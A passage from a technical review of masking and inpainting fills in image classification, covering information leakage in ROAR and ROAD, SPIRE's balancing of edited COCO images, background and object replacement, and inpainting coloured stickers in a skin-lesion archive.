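The left side starts with the mask and adds whatever the image contributes beyond it. The right side starts with the image and adds whatever the mask contributes. Moving the last term across gives the identity that Rong and colleagues derive:

I(x';C) = I(C;x'|M) + I(C;M) − I(C;M|x')

The term on the left is all the class information in the filled image, which is what the retrained classifier can use. The first term on the right, which Rong and colleagues call the feature information, is the class information the image adds once the mask is known. It is the only part that a test such as ROAR should measure. I(C;M) is the mask information, which is the class information in the outline of the removed region alone. The last term, which they call the mitigator, is the class information the mask would still add once the filled image is known. It can be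 larger when the fill hides the mask better.

With a constant fill, the mitigator is zero. Anyone who sees the image can recover the mask by marking every pixel of the fill colour, with errors only at the rare real pixels of exactly that colour. If we ignore those pixels, the mask adds no information to the image, so H(M|x') = 0. The mitigator cannot exceed H(M|x'), so nothing is subtracted and the mask information counts in full.

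Rong and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that has to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation method marks the object, so the test removes it. Suppose that both sides are equally common and the background gives no hint:

| Fill | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Left in the filled image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant grey | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
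| Undetectable background | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

With the grey fill, a retrained classifier can label every image correctly even after the object is removed, because the mask reveals the class. ROAR would then give a perfect explanation a very poor score.

### How much the masks alone revealed

Rong and colleagues measured how well masks alone predict the class on CIFAR-10. They computed masks with eight explanation methods and trained a ResNet-18 on them as black-and-white images, with no pixel values from the photographs. Masks from a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients gave an accuracy of almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

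They then tested whether a small network with three convolutional layers could recover the masks from the filled images by classifying each pixel as original or filled. With a constant fill, it made almost no mistakes, so the mitigator must be close to zero.

Masks over stickers or rulers should reveal less about the class than explanation masks do. An explanation mask depends on a trained classifier's response to the whole image, including the object's outline, so it can contain much of the class information the classifier extracted. A mask over a sticker depends only on the sticker, so it can reveal the class only to the extent that stickers are associated with one class.

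### Hiding the mask with noisy linear imputation

The identity suggests two remedies. A fill that hides the mask makes the mitigator larger, and a mask that has nothing to do with the class makes the mask information zero. Rong and colleagues chose to hide the mask, using the interpolation described earlier, which they call noisy linear imputation. Take a small patch of an image in which two neighbouring pixels, a and b, are missing:

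| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 130 | 130 |
| 200 | **a** | **b** | 130 |
| 200 | 200 | 130 | 130 |

1. Write the weighted mean of the eight neighbours as one equation for each missing pixel:
   a = (200 + 200 + 200 + b)/6 + (200 + 200 + 130 + 130)/12
   b = (130 + 130 + 130 + a)/6 + (200 + 200 + 130 + 130)/12
2. Solve the two equations together. The solution is a = 180 and b = 150, a gradual step from the light side to the dark side.
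3. Add a little random noise to both values.

The small detection network made far more mistakes with noisy linear imputation than with a constant fill. In the retraining test, the effect was clearest for the method whose masks had revealed the most about the class. With the top-ranked half of the pixels replaced, retrained networks reached 75.0% accuracy with the constant fill and 67.5% with noisy linear imputation.

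Noisy linear imputation also made the test more consistent. Researchers can remove either the most important pixels first or the least important first. A good explanation method should make accuracy fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, so both versions should rank the methods alike. With a constant fill, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01, where 1 would mean full agreement. Leakage explains this well, because it raises accuracy in both versions, and high accuracy counts against a method in the first case and in its favour in the second. The SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients came last in one ranking and first in the other. With noisy linear imputation it came first in both, and the correlation rose to 0.61.

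The new fill also made retraining less important. Rankings from retrained networks now closely matched those from the original network, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two directions, up from 0.15 and 0.09. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining, which cut the time per explanation method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds, and called the result ROAD, for Remove and Debias. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses ROAD on ImageNet as a test that guards against leakage.

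The results were weaker on Food-101, a dataset of larger food photographs. With retraining, agreement between the two directions rose from −0.26 to 0.26, but without retraining, as in ROAD, it fell from 0.32 to −0.03. Rong and colleagues point out that the methods scored so similarly on this dataset that small differences could change their ranking.

They also tried filling the deleted pixels with a generative network. It hid the mask even better, but it added new markings to a dog's coat and produced visible artefacts when most of the image was missing. It also took a lot of computation to train, so they recommend the linear method.

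Noisy linear imputation probably would not hide the mask over a sticker as well as it hid the missing pixels in the detection test. That test removed pixels at random, so most of them had visible neighbours unless the share removed was very large. Removing a sticker leaves one large hole, and interpolation fills its middle with a smooth gradient that has no skin texture. A network could probably recognise such a patch, even with added noise.

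Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, give a condition under which a fill cannot leak. The hidden values must be replaced with random draws from the values plausible given the visible ones, so that filled data cannot be told apart from real data. This is hard to achieve, so they instead draw each feature separately from its values across the whole dataset. A model could still notice that the drawn values do not fit their surroundings, but this is much harder than learning what a single constant fill value means. They found no leakage with this method in their experiments, which mostly used tables of numbers.

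Their condition has to change when the aim is to remove a shortcut. In the skin archive, a hole near the edge of a benign image could plausibly contain a sticker, so a perfect fill would sometimes paint the sticker back. The fill must instead imitate images without stickers.

### Choosing masks that have nothing to do with the class

Other researchers prevent the leak by training on random masks, which carry no information about the class. To check explanations, Jethani and colleagues train a separate model on images in which a coin flip decides whether each pixel stays. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, continue training an existing classifier on images with random parts removed. In both cases the classifier adapts to the fill, as it does in ROAR. Zheng and colleagues also let the test remove no larger a share of the image than was removed in training.

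Even without this leak, some masks do more harm than others, because a mask's shape also affects how much evidence it hides. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) retrained networks on photographs of 200 bird species after removing half of each image at random. Accuracy was 71.0% when the missing half consisted of scattered pixels and 28.2% when it was a single rectangle. Scattered holes leave enough neighbouring pixels to reconstruct the bird, but a rectangle can remove it altogether, which lowers the feature information in the identity.

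An explanation method can do better on these tests without explaining the classifier any better. Song and colleagues blurred the importance scores before choosing which pixels to remove, which makes the masks more compact but cannot add any information about the classifier. The blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. They treat this as a separate problem from leakage. The 63.5% accuracy with nine tenths of the pixels removed is no reassurance to anyone covering a sticker, because a sticker mask is compact and can hide part of a mole completely.

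### Grey ovals over coloured stickers

Rong and colleagues did not apply their identity to masks that cover a known shortcut. The following calculation does so. It is original to this text and uses the image counts that Nauta and colleagues give for their skin archive:

| | Sticker | No sticker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 8,973 | 10,325 | 19,298 |
| Malignant | 0 | 2,506 | 2,506 |
| Total | 8,973 | 12,831 | 21,804 |

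Overall, 88.5% of the images are benign and 11.5% malignant, so the entropy of the label is

H(C) = −0.885 log₂ 0.885 − 0.115 log₂ 0.115 ≈ 0.515 bits

Every image with a sticker is benign, which leaves no uncertainty about its label. Of the images without one, 19.5% are malignant, which leaves 0.712 bits. These images make up 58.8% of the collection, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.588 × 0.712 ≈ 0.419 bits. Knowing whether an image has a sticker therefore removes about 0.095 bits of uncertainty (0.5146 − 0.4193 before rounding), a little under a fifth of the label's entropy.

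Covering each sticker with a grey oval changes the shortcut's appearance but keeps all of its information. The same 8,973 benign images have an oval and no other image does, so the mask information is again 0.095 bits. The oval's position and shape add no information about the class, since any image with an oval is benign. The mitigator is zero because the fill is a constant grey. An undetectable fill would cancel the leak, which is the hope behind retraining on inpainted stickers, as Nauta and colleagues did.

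Accuracy alone can miss a leak like this. Most images with an oval are benign, and so are most images without one, so someone who knows only whether there is an oval should always guess benign. That guess is right 88.5% of the time, the same as it would be without knowing about the oval. But knowing about the oval changes the probability of cancer from 11.5% to either 0% or 19.5%, and a classifier can combine this with the mole's appearance.

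The remedy is to put grey ovals into malignant images as well. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) defines the goal: knowing which parts were selected must not change the probabilities of the labels. Ovals cover 46.5% of the benign images, so they must also appear in 46.5% of the malignant ones, which is about 1,165 images chosen at random. Work on grey boxes in ordinary photographs follows a similar balancing rule. The number matters in both directions:

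| Malignant images with a grey oval | Information in the oval's presence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.095 bits |
| 580 | 0.017 bits |
| 1,165 | 0.000 bits |
| 2,506 (all) | 0.116 bits |

Adding half the required ovals removes more than four fifths of the leak. Adding ovals to every malignant image would make the leak worse than it was with the stickers, because any image without an oval would then be certain to be benign.

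The zero in the table refers only to whether an image has an oval. For the whole mask to carry no information about the class, the ovals in malignant images must also match those in benign images in number, size, shape, angle and position. Since the stickers lie near the edge, an oval in the middle of an image would mark it as malignant. Copying masks from randomly chosen benign images onto the malignant ones avoids this.

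Copied masks can still reveal the class through their position relative to the mole. Nauta and colleagues inserted stickers into 492 malignant test images but kept only 361, because in the others the sticker covered part of the lesion. If real stickers rarely overlap a mole, an oval that overlaps one suggests a malignant image, even though the masks alone are perfectly balanced. In the identity, this clue is part of the feature information, because detecting it requires both the mask and the visible pixels. Moving the oval off the mole prevents the overlap but may change the distribution of positions, so both classes would need the same placement rule.

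The balance may also fail for some kinds of mole. Nauta and colleagues suspect that stickers are more common beside clearly benign moles. If so, fewer than 46.5% of hard-to-judge benign moles have an oval, while random placement adds an oval to 46.5% of the malignant moles that look like them. Among these difficult cases, an oval would then be weak evidence of cancer. Avoiding this would require balancing the ovals separately for easy and difficult moles.

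## Grey boxes, noise and generated fills in ordinary photographs

In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) built a training procedure based on adding masks to both classes until the masks no longer reveal the label. They named it SPIRE (Spurious Pattern Identification and REpair) and tested it on COCO.

Their main example is a network trained to report which objects appear in a photograph. It detects the tennis racket in 86.6% of images that show a racket with a person, but in only 41.2% of those that show a racket without a person. Every image in which it wrongly reports a racket contains a person. Relying on people to detect rackets works well on COCO, where 99% of the racket images also contain a person.

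Unlike stickers, people will keep appearing in future photographs, so the network has to cope with them. The aim is therefore to make a person's presence uninformative about rackets, which requires images with both, with each alone, and with neither.

### Measuring reliance with a grey box

SPIRE sorts the images into four groups by whether they contain only a racket, only a person, both or neither. In the images with both, it then covers the people with grey rectangles, leaving the racket visible, and counts how often the network's prediction about the racket changes. The prediction changed in 63% of these images.

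Jain and colleagues found on ImageNet that grey rectangles alone can change a prediction. Plumb and colleagues therefore checked how often covering an object changed the prediction across all the pairs of objects they considered. The average was 10.0% and the median 7.7%, so the fill alone is unlikely to explain the 63% for tennis players. The comparison is imperfect because a tennis player often fills more of the picture than the average object. But the difference between 86.6% and 41.2% comes from unedited photographs and supports the same conclusion.

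### Why half of the grey boxes should come with a racket

The obvious repair is to add these covered images to the training set, since they show rackets without people. But every grey box would then be in an image with a racket:

P(racket | grey box) = 1

The network could then use the box to recognise rackets, just as it could use a grey oval to recognise benign moles.

SPIRE moves the training set towards a balance in which a person appears in half of the images with a racket and half of those without. It is also designed to keep P(racket | artefact) at 0.5, where an artefact is any trace of editing, such as a grey box or an object pasted in from another photograph.

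Take 200 images, of which half contain a racket and half contain a person, and let p be the share of images with a person that also have a racket. With p = 0.9, there are 90 images with both objects, 90 with neither and 10 in each of the other two groups. SPIRE edits copies of the images in the two large groups. It makes each kind of edit with probability (2p − 1)/2p, which is 0.8/1.8 or four ninths, so it produces about 40 copies of each kind:

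| Edit | Copies | Racket in the result | Person in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the person in an image with both | 40 | Yes | No |
| Cover the racket in an image with both | 40 | No | Yes |
| Paste a racket into an image with neither | 40 | Yes | No |
| Paste a person into an image with neither | 40 | No | Yes |

Each of the small groups grows from 10 images to 90. Half of the 80 grey boxes are in images with a racket, as are half of the 80 pasted objects, so a single box or pasted object no longer helps predict the label.

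With p = 0.1, the two objects rarely appear together, and the same calculation gives a worse result. The small groups are now the images with both objects and those with neither. To fill the first group, SPIRE has to paste a racket beside a person or a person beside a racket, so every image it adds contains a racket. To fill the second, it has to cover the racket or the person in an image that has only one of them, so none of the images it adds contain a racket. Therefore P(racket | pasted object) = 1 and P(racket | grey box) = 0, although the four groups are the same size.

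The table compares SPIRE with QCEC, a 2019 method by Shetty, Schiele and Fritz. QCEC removes either the main or the accompanying object from each image, choosing at random when both are present.

| Group | p = 0.9: original | SPIRE | QCEC | p = 0.1: original | SPIRE | QCEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Racket only | 10 | 90 | 55 | 90 | 90 | 95 |
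| Person only | 10 | 90 | 55 | 90 | 90 | 95 |
| Neither | 90 | 90 | 110 | 10 | 90 | 190 |

With QCEC and p = 0.9, 62% of the images with a person contain a racket, compared with 33% of those without a person. The link remains, but it is weaker than the original 90% and 10%. The edits also give information about whether a racket is present, since only 45 of the 110 edited copies contain one, and at p = 0.1 only 5 of 190 do.

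### When rackets are rare

Only 3% of images in the full COCO dataset contain a tennis racket. Making all four groups the same size would take far more edited images than real ones. SPIRE instead adds the same number of covered images, δ, to the racket-only and person-only groups, with δ chosen so that rackets become equally common with and without people.

Suppose that 1,060 photographs include 30 with both objects, 5 with only a racket, 550 with only a person and 475 with neither. Rackets appear in 30 of the 580 images with people (5.2%) and 5 of the 480 without (1.0%). The equation is

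30 / (580 + δ) = (5 + δ) / (480 + δ)

and its positive solution is δ = 20. SPIRE then covers the person in 20 images and the racket in another 20, and both shares become 5%.

Half of the images with grey boxes now contain a racket, compared with only 5% of all images. A box therefore makes a racket ten times as likely, so the box is still a clue. Splitting the boxes evenly between images with and without rackets differs from the rule above for the skin archive, where the ovals had to be equally common in benign and malignant images. The two rules agree only when the classes are the same size.

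Plumb and colleagues considered the other rule but chose 0.5 because a network that relies on the box alone will then be wrong half the time, which training penalizes heavily. They also point out that they never test on images with boxes. A network could still lower its training loss by raising its racket score slightly whenever a box is present, but this would do no harm on untouched photographs. In a clinic that covers stickers before diagnosis, the boxes would also be present at test time, so equal frequency in both classes would be safer.

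### Results on COCO

Plumb and colleagues tested SPIRE under controlled conditions by building training sets of 2,000 images for 13 pairs of objects, varying p from 0.025 to 0.975. For five of the pairs, the network lost little or no accuracy even when the two objects almost always appeared together. A strong correlation does not always produce a shortcut, so a user who covers every correlated object may be hiding things the network never relied on.

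For the other eight pairs, they measured accuracy on a balanced mix of unedited images. SPIRE was the most accurate of the six methods they compared when p was at most 0.2 or at least 0.8. None of the methods made much difference when p was close to 0.5. The good results at low p are surprising because the boxes and pasted objects completely reveal the label at those values.

The choice of fill made little difference. For the pair bottle and person, with p = 0.95, retraining only the network's last layer gave a balanced accuracy of 70.4% with grey boxes and 70.2% with a trained inpainting network. Retraining all layers gave 69.4% and 68.2%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fill, because the grey boxes covered the object's whole bounding rectangle and the inpainting covered only the area inside its outline.

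The choice of which images received a box mattered more. Plumb and colleagues tested two rival schemes with the same grey boxes, one that removed either object at random and one that always removed the main object. SPIRE still had the highest balanced accuracy. The rival schemes reduced false alarms caused by the accompanying object somewhat more, but usually lost so much accuracy elsewhere that they did worse overall.

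They then searched about 2,700 pairs in the full dataset and found 29 in which covering one object changed the prediction for the other at least 40% of the time. Some were predictable, such as the network relying on dining tables to report forks. In others, one object made the network less likely to report the other, as a cat did for a tie. SPIRE retrained the last layer to correct all 29 together. The scores below are average precision, the measure used earlier for detecting people. The last two rows come from datasets that show objects in unusual settings.

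| Test images | Before | After SPIRE |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, as collected | 64.1 | 63.7 |
| COCO, balanced for each shortcut | 46.2 | 47.3 |
| UnRel | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| SpatialSense | 20.3 | 20.7 |

These gains are small, and the last is within the variation between runs. Reliance on the shortcuts fell more clearly. The gap in accuracy between images that show the main object with and without its companion shrank by 14% on average, and the corresponding gap for images without the main object shrank by 28%. Much of this would not show up in plain accuracy, because a network can close such a gap partly by doing worse on the images where the shortcut used to help.

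### Runways, where the boxes still reveal the label

In another experiment, the network was trained to tell runways from streets, using 1,134 COCO images with "runway" in the caption and 12,543 with "street". Aeroplanes were the shortcut, and covering them in a runway image changed the prediction 50.7% of the time.

SPIRE could not balance the grey boxes by editing the main object, because removing a plane does not turn a runway into a street. Instead, it covered the planes with grey boxes in every image that had them and pasted planes into every image that did not, keeping the originals as well. The boxes were then as closely linked to runways as the planes had been. Even so, average precision on balanced images rose from 48.9 to 83.2, a gain far larger than the variation over the sixteen runs. On images as collected, it fell only from 95.0 to 92.8.

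An invented example with rounder numbers shows how this can happen. Of 100 runway images, 90 contain planes, and of 1,000 street images, 10 do. After the edits there are twice as many:

| Kind of image | Runway | Street | Share that are runways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original with planes | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Original without planes | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Planes covered with grey | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Planes pasted in | 10 | 990 | 1% |

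The rows with visible planes total 100 runways and 1,000 streets, and so do the rows without. The presence of a plane, real or pasted, therefore no longer predicts the label, and a network that predicts "runway" whenever it detects a plane is penalized on the 990 streets with pasted planes. These pasted planes probably account for most of the effect.

A grey box still indicates a runway with 90% certainty, and the network may well learn this. If it does, it will learn less about tarmac from the covered runway images than it might have, but the rule won't affect its test predictions because no test photograph contains a box. The same reasoning may explain why SPIRE helped at low p. If someone covered the planes in the test photographs as well, the network could use the boxes to identify runway images, and a high score would be weak evidence that it recognises runways.

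The explanation may not hold if a network can tell a pasted plane from a photographed one. The network could then keep its old rule for photographed planes, since 90% of those in the example's unedited images still appear with a runway. The result suggests that the network did not make this distinction well, perhaps because pasted planes come from real photographs too.

Balancing the artefacts does not remove this problem. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) prove in *From Fake to Real* that adding synthetic images to a biased dataset always leaves some link between the label and the combination of the shortcut and the image's origin, real or synthetic. This is because the real images stay as biased as before, while the synthetic ones tend to have the opposite bias to compensate.

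SPIRE's balanced case at p = 0.9 has this flaw too. A grey box by itself doesn't help predict whether there is a racket, but images with a grey box and a visible person never have a racket, while those with a grey box and no person always do. In principle, a network can label every edited image using only the grey box and whether a person is visible.

Qraitem and colleagues propose training on the two kinds of image in separate stages, first on a balanced set of fully synthetic images and then on the real ones. On face photographs in which age was a shortcut for gender, with 95% of each class showing the majority combination of age and gender, this did over 10 percentage points better than mixing the two kinds. The second stage can bring the original bias back, so they recommend combining it with a correction that gives more weight to the rare groups.

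### Replacing the background, or the object and the label

SPIRE requires knowing which object is the shortcut. Chang and colleagues (2021) needed only an outline or a rectangle around the labelled object in their experiments, and treated the rest of the picture as potentially spurious. They trained on the original images together with two kinds of edited image.

A factual image keeps the object and its label but replaces the background, so a dog on a noisy background is still labelled "dog". This extends the usual remedy, covering the shortcut, to everything outside the object.

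A counterfactual image keeps the background and replaces the object. The lawn remains but the dog is gone, so the label becomes "not dog". Since no single class is now correct, the training objective uses

−log(1 − P(dog))

where P(dog) is the probability that the network still gives to the old label. If the empty lawn gets a probability of 0.9, the loss is 2.3. At 0.1 it is only 0.1. The network therefore has to stop treating the lawn as evidence for a dog. Chang and colleagues also tried asking for equal probabilities for all classes, which worked poorly.

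Most of the fills were described earlier: grey, noise, shuffled pixels, tiled background and inpainting by the Contextual Attention network. Backgrounds can also be replaced with the background of an image from another class, or altered with an adversarial pattern, which slightly changes each background pixel in the direction that disturbs the classifier most.

On ImageNet-9, Chang and colleagues used masks that followed the object's outline for factual images, where the object stays visible anyway. For counterfactual images they used rectangles, because a dog-shaped hole still shows the shape of a dog. Training on such holes with the label "not dog" would teach the network to treat a dog's outline as evidence against a dog. A rectangle hides the outline but also covers some background, and it still reveals the object's size and proportions.

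Even a rectangular fill can give the network a shortcut, because the old label is always wrong when the fill appears in a counterfactual image. The network could learn to lower that label's score whenever it sees a grey rectangle, and still rely on lawns in all other photographs. A natural-looking fill makes this shortcut harder to learn, so it should work better for this kind of edit.

### Results by fill

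Chang and colleagues tested on three datasets. ImageNet-9 groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, and its hardest test version puts each object on a background from the next class. Waterbirds consists of composite pictures. In its training set, 95% of the images show water birds over water or land birds over land, and the flipped test images reverse these pairings. The third dataset contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest, with test images from locations absent from the training data. All the networks were variants of ResNet-50.

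The saliency penalty in the table is an explanation penalty on the background pixels. The camera-trap scores are areas under the curve, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The other scores are accuracies.

| Addition to training | ImageNet-9, original | ImageNet-9, next class's background | Waterbirds, flipped | Camera traps, new places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 47.5 | 76.1 | 70.2 |
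| Saliency penalty | 82.5 | 48.5 | 77.6 | 72.2 |
| Object replaced: grey | 82.4 | 48.8 | 81.9 | 69.7 |
| Object replaced: noise | 82.5 | 49.3 | 73.2 | 70.8 |
| Object replaced: shuffled | 82.6 | 48.4 | 71.7 | 68.9 |
| Object replaced: tiled | 81.9 | 45.9 | 81.6 | 70.4 |
| Object replaced: inpainted | 80.5 | 50.0 | 85.6 | 70.1 |
| Background replaced: noise | 83.2 | 53.0 | 80.7 | 70.9 |
| Background replaced: shuffled | 83.5 | 53.3 | 79.6 | 70.8 |
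| Background replaced: adversarial | 82.6 | 47.9 | 69.3 | 71.9 |
| Both kinds of edit | 81.2 | 54.2 | 89.6 | 72.3 |
| Both kinds of edit and the penalty | 81.9 | 55.5 | 90.6 | 73.2 |

Combining the two kinds of edit means an inpainted object with a shuffled background on ImageNet-9, an inpainted object with a noisy background on Waterbirds, and a tiled object with a shuffled background on the camera-trap images.

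Several fills did worse than leaving the images unchanged. Replacing the bird with noise or its own shuffled pixels lowered accuracy on flipped Waterbirds images by 3 to 4 points, and an adversarial background lowered it by almost 7. Tiling helped on Waterbirds, but on ImageNet-9 it lowered accuracy from 71.0% to 58.8% even when the new background came from the same class. The shortfalls on the camera traps are too small to interpret because results there often varied by two points or more between three runs.

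The shuffled bird may have done harm because shuffling keeps its colours. The network would then learn that a patch with the colours of a water bird is not a water bird, which would make it less likely to use plumage. Chang and colleagues do not test this explanation, but they observe that replacing objects works best when the result looks natural, and inpainting was the best fill for objects on the first two datasets.

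Crude fills were good enough for backgrounds. Noise and shuffled pixels improved accuracy on every test that shifted the background, and on ImageNet-9 they also improved it on the original images. A network that merely stopped using the background should do slightly worse on photographs where the background helps, so ignoring the background may not fully explain the gains on the shifted tests.

The two effects can be separated by measuring how much the probability of the next class rises when an object is moved to that class's background. The rise was 10.1 percentage points for the unmodified network, 9.9 with the penalty, 9.2 with shuffled backgrounds, 7.4 with inpainted objects and 6.8 with all three combined. Shuffled backgrounds gave the highest accuracy of any single method but barely reduced reliance on the background. Chang and colleagues think much of the benefit of shuffling comes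 from the additional pictures of each object, which help the network recognise it better.

They recommend trying every fill and keeping the best. This requires images in which the shortcut fails, like the flipped Waterbirds pictures. Choosing a fill for Waterbirds by its score on ordinary test images would have led to a bad choice. The inpainted bird scored 95.2% on those images, the lowest of the single methods, compared with 98.4% with no change.

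### Editing compared with the penalty

Used alone, the penalty gained about a point on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds, less than the best edits did. On the camera-trap images, it did better than any single edit. The animals there take up little of the picture, the backgrounds vary with light and vegetation, and the inpainting network's training data included no such scenes, so a method that needs no fill has an advantage.

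Combining the penalty with the edits also helped on the camera traps. Tiling alone scored 70.4, the penalty alone 72.2, and the two together 74.0, the best result in new places. On ImageNet-9, adding the penalty to inpainted objects or to shuffled backgrounds made little difference, and its effect on the full combination was within the variation between runs. On Waterbirds, it added one point to the full combination.

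Choosing the penalty's strength was no easier than choosing a fill, since the best value was 0.0001 on ImageNet-9, 10 on Waterbirds and 100 on the camera traps. With a strength of 1,000 on Waterbirds, the network's explanation maps overlapped with the bird more than those of any other network in the comparison, but its accuracy on flipped images fell to 72.4%, below that of the unmodified network. The network trained with inpainted objects had maps no better than the unmodified network's, but its accuracy was 85.6%.

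Across all the trained networks, the quality of the explanation maps explained 40% of the variation in accuracy on the hardest ImageNet-9 images, 16% on camera-trap images from new places and 8% on flipped Waterbirds images. An explanation map that highlights the object is therefore poor evidence that covering a shortcut has worked.

### Newer fills and newer tests

Diffusion models have made it possible to do more than empty the masked region. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, replace the object with one from the other class and change the label to match, so that a land bird in a forest becomes a water bird in the same forest. Their procedure has four steps:

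1. Teach the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator, a new word for each class from a few dozen example images.
2. Outline the object with a segmentation model and let the generator paint the other class's object in its place.
3. Discard unconvincing results, using the original classifier. The old label has to lose probability, and the repainted region has to contribute enough to the new one.
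4. Retrain the classifier on the original and the generated images.

On Waterbirds, accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background rose from 74.6% to 93.0%. It was 91.3% without the third step and 88.9% without the new words. The filter removed 924 of 2,412 generated images. On a set of cat and dog photographs, it removed three quarters of the images in which a dog was meant to become a cat, often because the dog was missing or too small to repaint. Accuracy in the worst group of that set rose from 67.0% to 81.2%.

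The improvement can lower average accuracy. When the task was to recognise blond hair and gender was the shortcut, accuracy in the worst group rose from 42.2% to 85.8%, but average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 87.3%. Similar results are possible without editing images. Retraining the last layer on balanced, labelled examples gave worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on hair colour.

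About 52% of the generated birds that passed the filter are water birds, so these images nearly meet SPIRE's rule that an artefact should accompany each label half the time. But nearly all the generated birds on land are water birds, and nearly all those on water are land birds, so the artefact and the background together predict the label. Qraitem and colleagues warn about this kind of combined clue. The classifier's high score on composite pictures without generated birds suggests that it did not rely heavily on the clue.

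The same comparison included MaskTune, which masks the regions that a trained classifier relies on most and then trains it for one more round. MaskTune reached 86.4% on Waterbirds but only 66.3% on the cats and dogs, slightly below the unmodified network. The method is based on the assumption that the most influential region is the shortcut, so when that region is the animal itself, the mask hides what the classifier needs.

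In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) come closest to repeating the 2021 experiments. They use almost the same fills and also cover objects with rectangles to avoid leaking their shape. However, they use the edited images to tune a small second network, which adjusts the classifier's raw scores during training, rather than to train the classifier directly.

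On a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest, the error rate was 21.9% without edited images. Replacing the object lowered it to between 19.1% and 19.7% across the four reported fills, and replacing the background lowered it to between 18.3% and 19.1%. Shuffled pixels were the best fill for objects here, although they had hurt results on Waterbirds. The differences between fills may be small because the classifier never trains on the fills themselves, so it has less opportunity to learn them, and because the images are tiny, which leaves little detail for a good fill to restore. On Waterbirds, the combined method reached 91.8% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 90.1% without edited images.

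Adversarial backgrounds were the worst choice on Waterbirds in 2021, and later work suggests that this was because they were implausible. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that small changes that keep an image realistic reduce reliance on shortcuts much more than adversarial changes do. Training on the realistic images gave 12% higher accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group than ordinary training.

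Training on more images can improve a network even if the edits do nothing about the shortcut, as with the shuffled backgrounds on ImageNet-9. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) controls for this. A person or a second network normally chooses which edited images to keep, but in the control they are chosen by coin toss. Any advantage over the control must come from the choice of images rather than their number.

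Recent papers provide material for larger tests on everyday scenes. *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (2025) provides 97,722 COCO images in which a diffusion model has replaced one object, and labels whether each new object suits the scene. *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* (2026) generates images of an object without the item that usually appears with it, discards any that still show that item, and tests separately on real images with and without the item.

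SPIRE's main lesson, that the choice of images to edit matters more than the fill, has not become standard practice. *Stranger Things* (2026), which tests five families of recognition models for reliance on companion objects, notes that existing methods for pasting or generating objects still follow the usual pairings, such as rackets beside people. The paper's sampling rule favours unusual combinations and works with any method that pastes objects into pictures. It reduced the models' reliance on companion objects without lowering overall performance.

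## Coloured stickers beside benign skin lesions

The skin archive has no images of a malignant lesion beside a sticker, so researchers have to make their own test images to see how a classifier would handle one. COCO, by contrast, has at least a few photographs of a racket without a person.

The stickers are elliptical colour calibration charts that appear in 46% of the benign images. Their presence provides the 0.095 bits of information calculated earlier. Nauta and colleagues painted skin over the stickers and retrained the classifier, measuring its response to a sticker before and after retraining.

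### From sticker to painted skin

Their procedure has four steps:

1. Find the sticker. An algorithm called SLIC divides the image into segments of similar colour, and a sticker usually forms a segment of its own. A program then picks out the segments whose average colour differs strongly from typical skin. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, had already made and published such masks, and Nauta and colleagues reused them.
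2. Widen the mask with an ellipse of 9 by 9 pixels, which adds about four pixels on every side, so that no rim of the sticker stays visible.
3. Fill the hole with the inpainting network described earlier, which went through the sticker-free skin images 25 times in training. Nauta and colleagues think more training might have given better fills, but they lacked the computing power.
4. Train a new classifier on the edited images, with the same settings as the original one.

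The colour rule in the first step uses the typical skin tone of white patients. It would need changing for darker skin, where a sticker may stand out less or the rule may treat ordinary skin as unusual.

The classifier is VGG16, a network with 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Nauta and colleagues started from a version pretrained on ImageNet, froze the convolutional layers and trained only the final layers. They set aside a fifth of the images for testing. They counted a lesion as malignant if the classifier gave it a probability of at least 0.4, rather than the usual 0.5, to miss fewer cancers.

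### The original and the retrained classifier

Sensitivity is the share of malignant lesions that a classifier recognises, and specificity is the share of benign ones. The last two rows use the 361 malignant test images in which an inserted sticker did not cover the lesion.

| Test images | Original: sensitivity | Original: specificity | Retrained: sensitivity | Retrained: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
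| All | 0.902 | 0.750 | 0.868 | 0.775 |
| Only those without stickers | 0.902 | 0.537 | 0.868 | 0.586 |
| The same, with a random ellipse inpainted | 0.870 | 0.559 | 0.793 | 0.632 |
| Benign, with sticker | – | 0.999 | – | 0.999 |
| Benign, sticker inpainted | – | 0.788 | – | 0.993 |
| Malignant, untouched | 0.886 | – | 0.839 | – |
| Malignant, sticker inserted | 0.191 | – | 0.512 | – |

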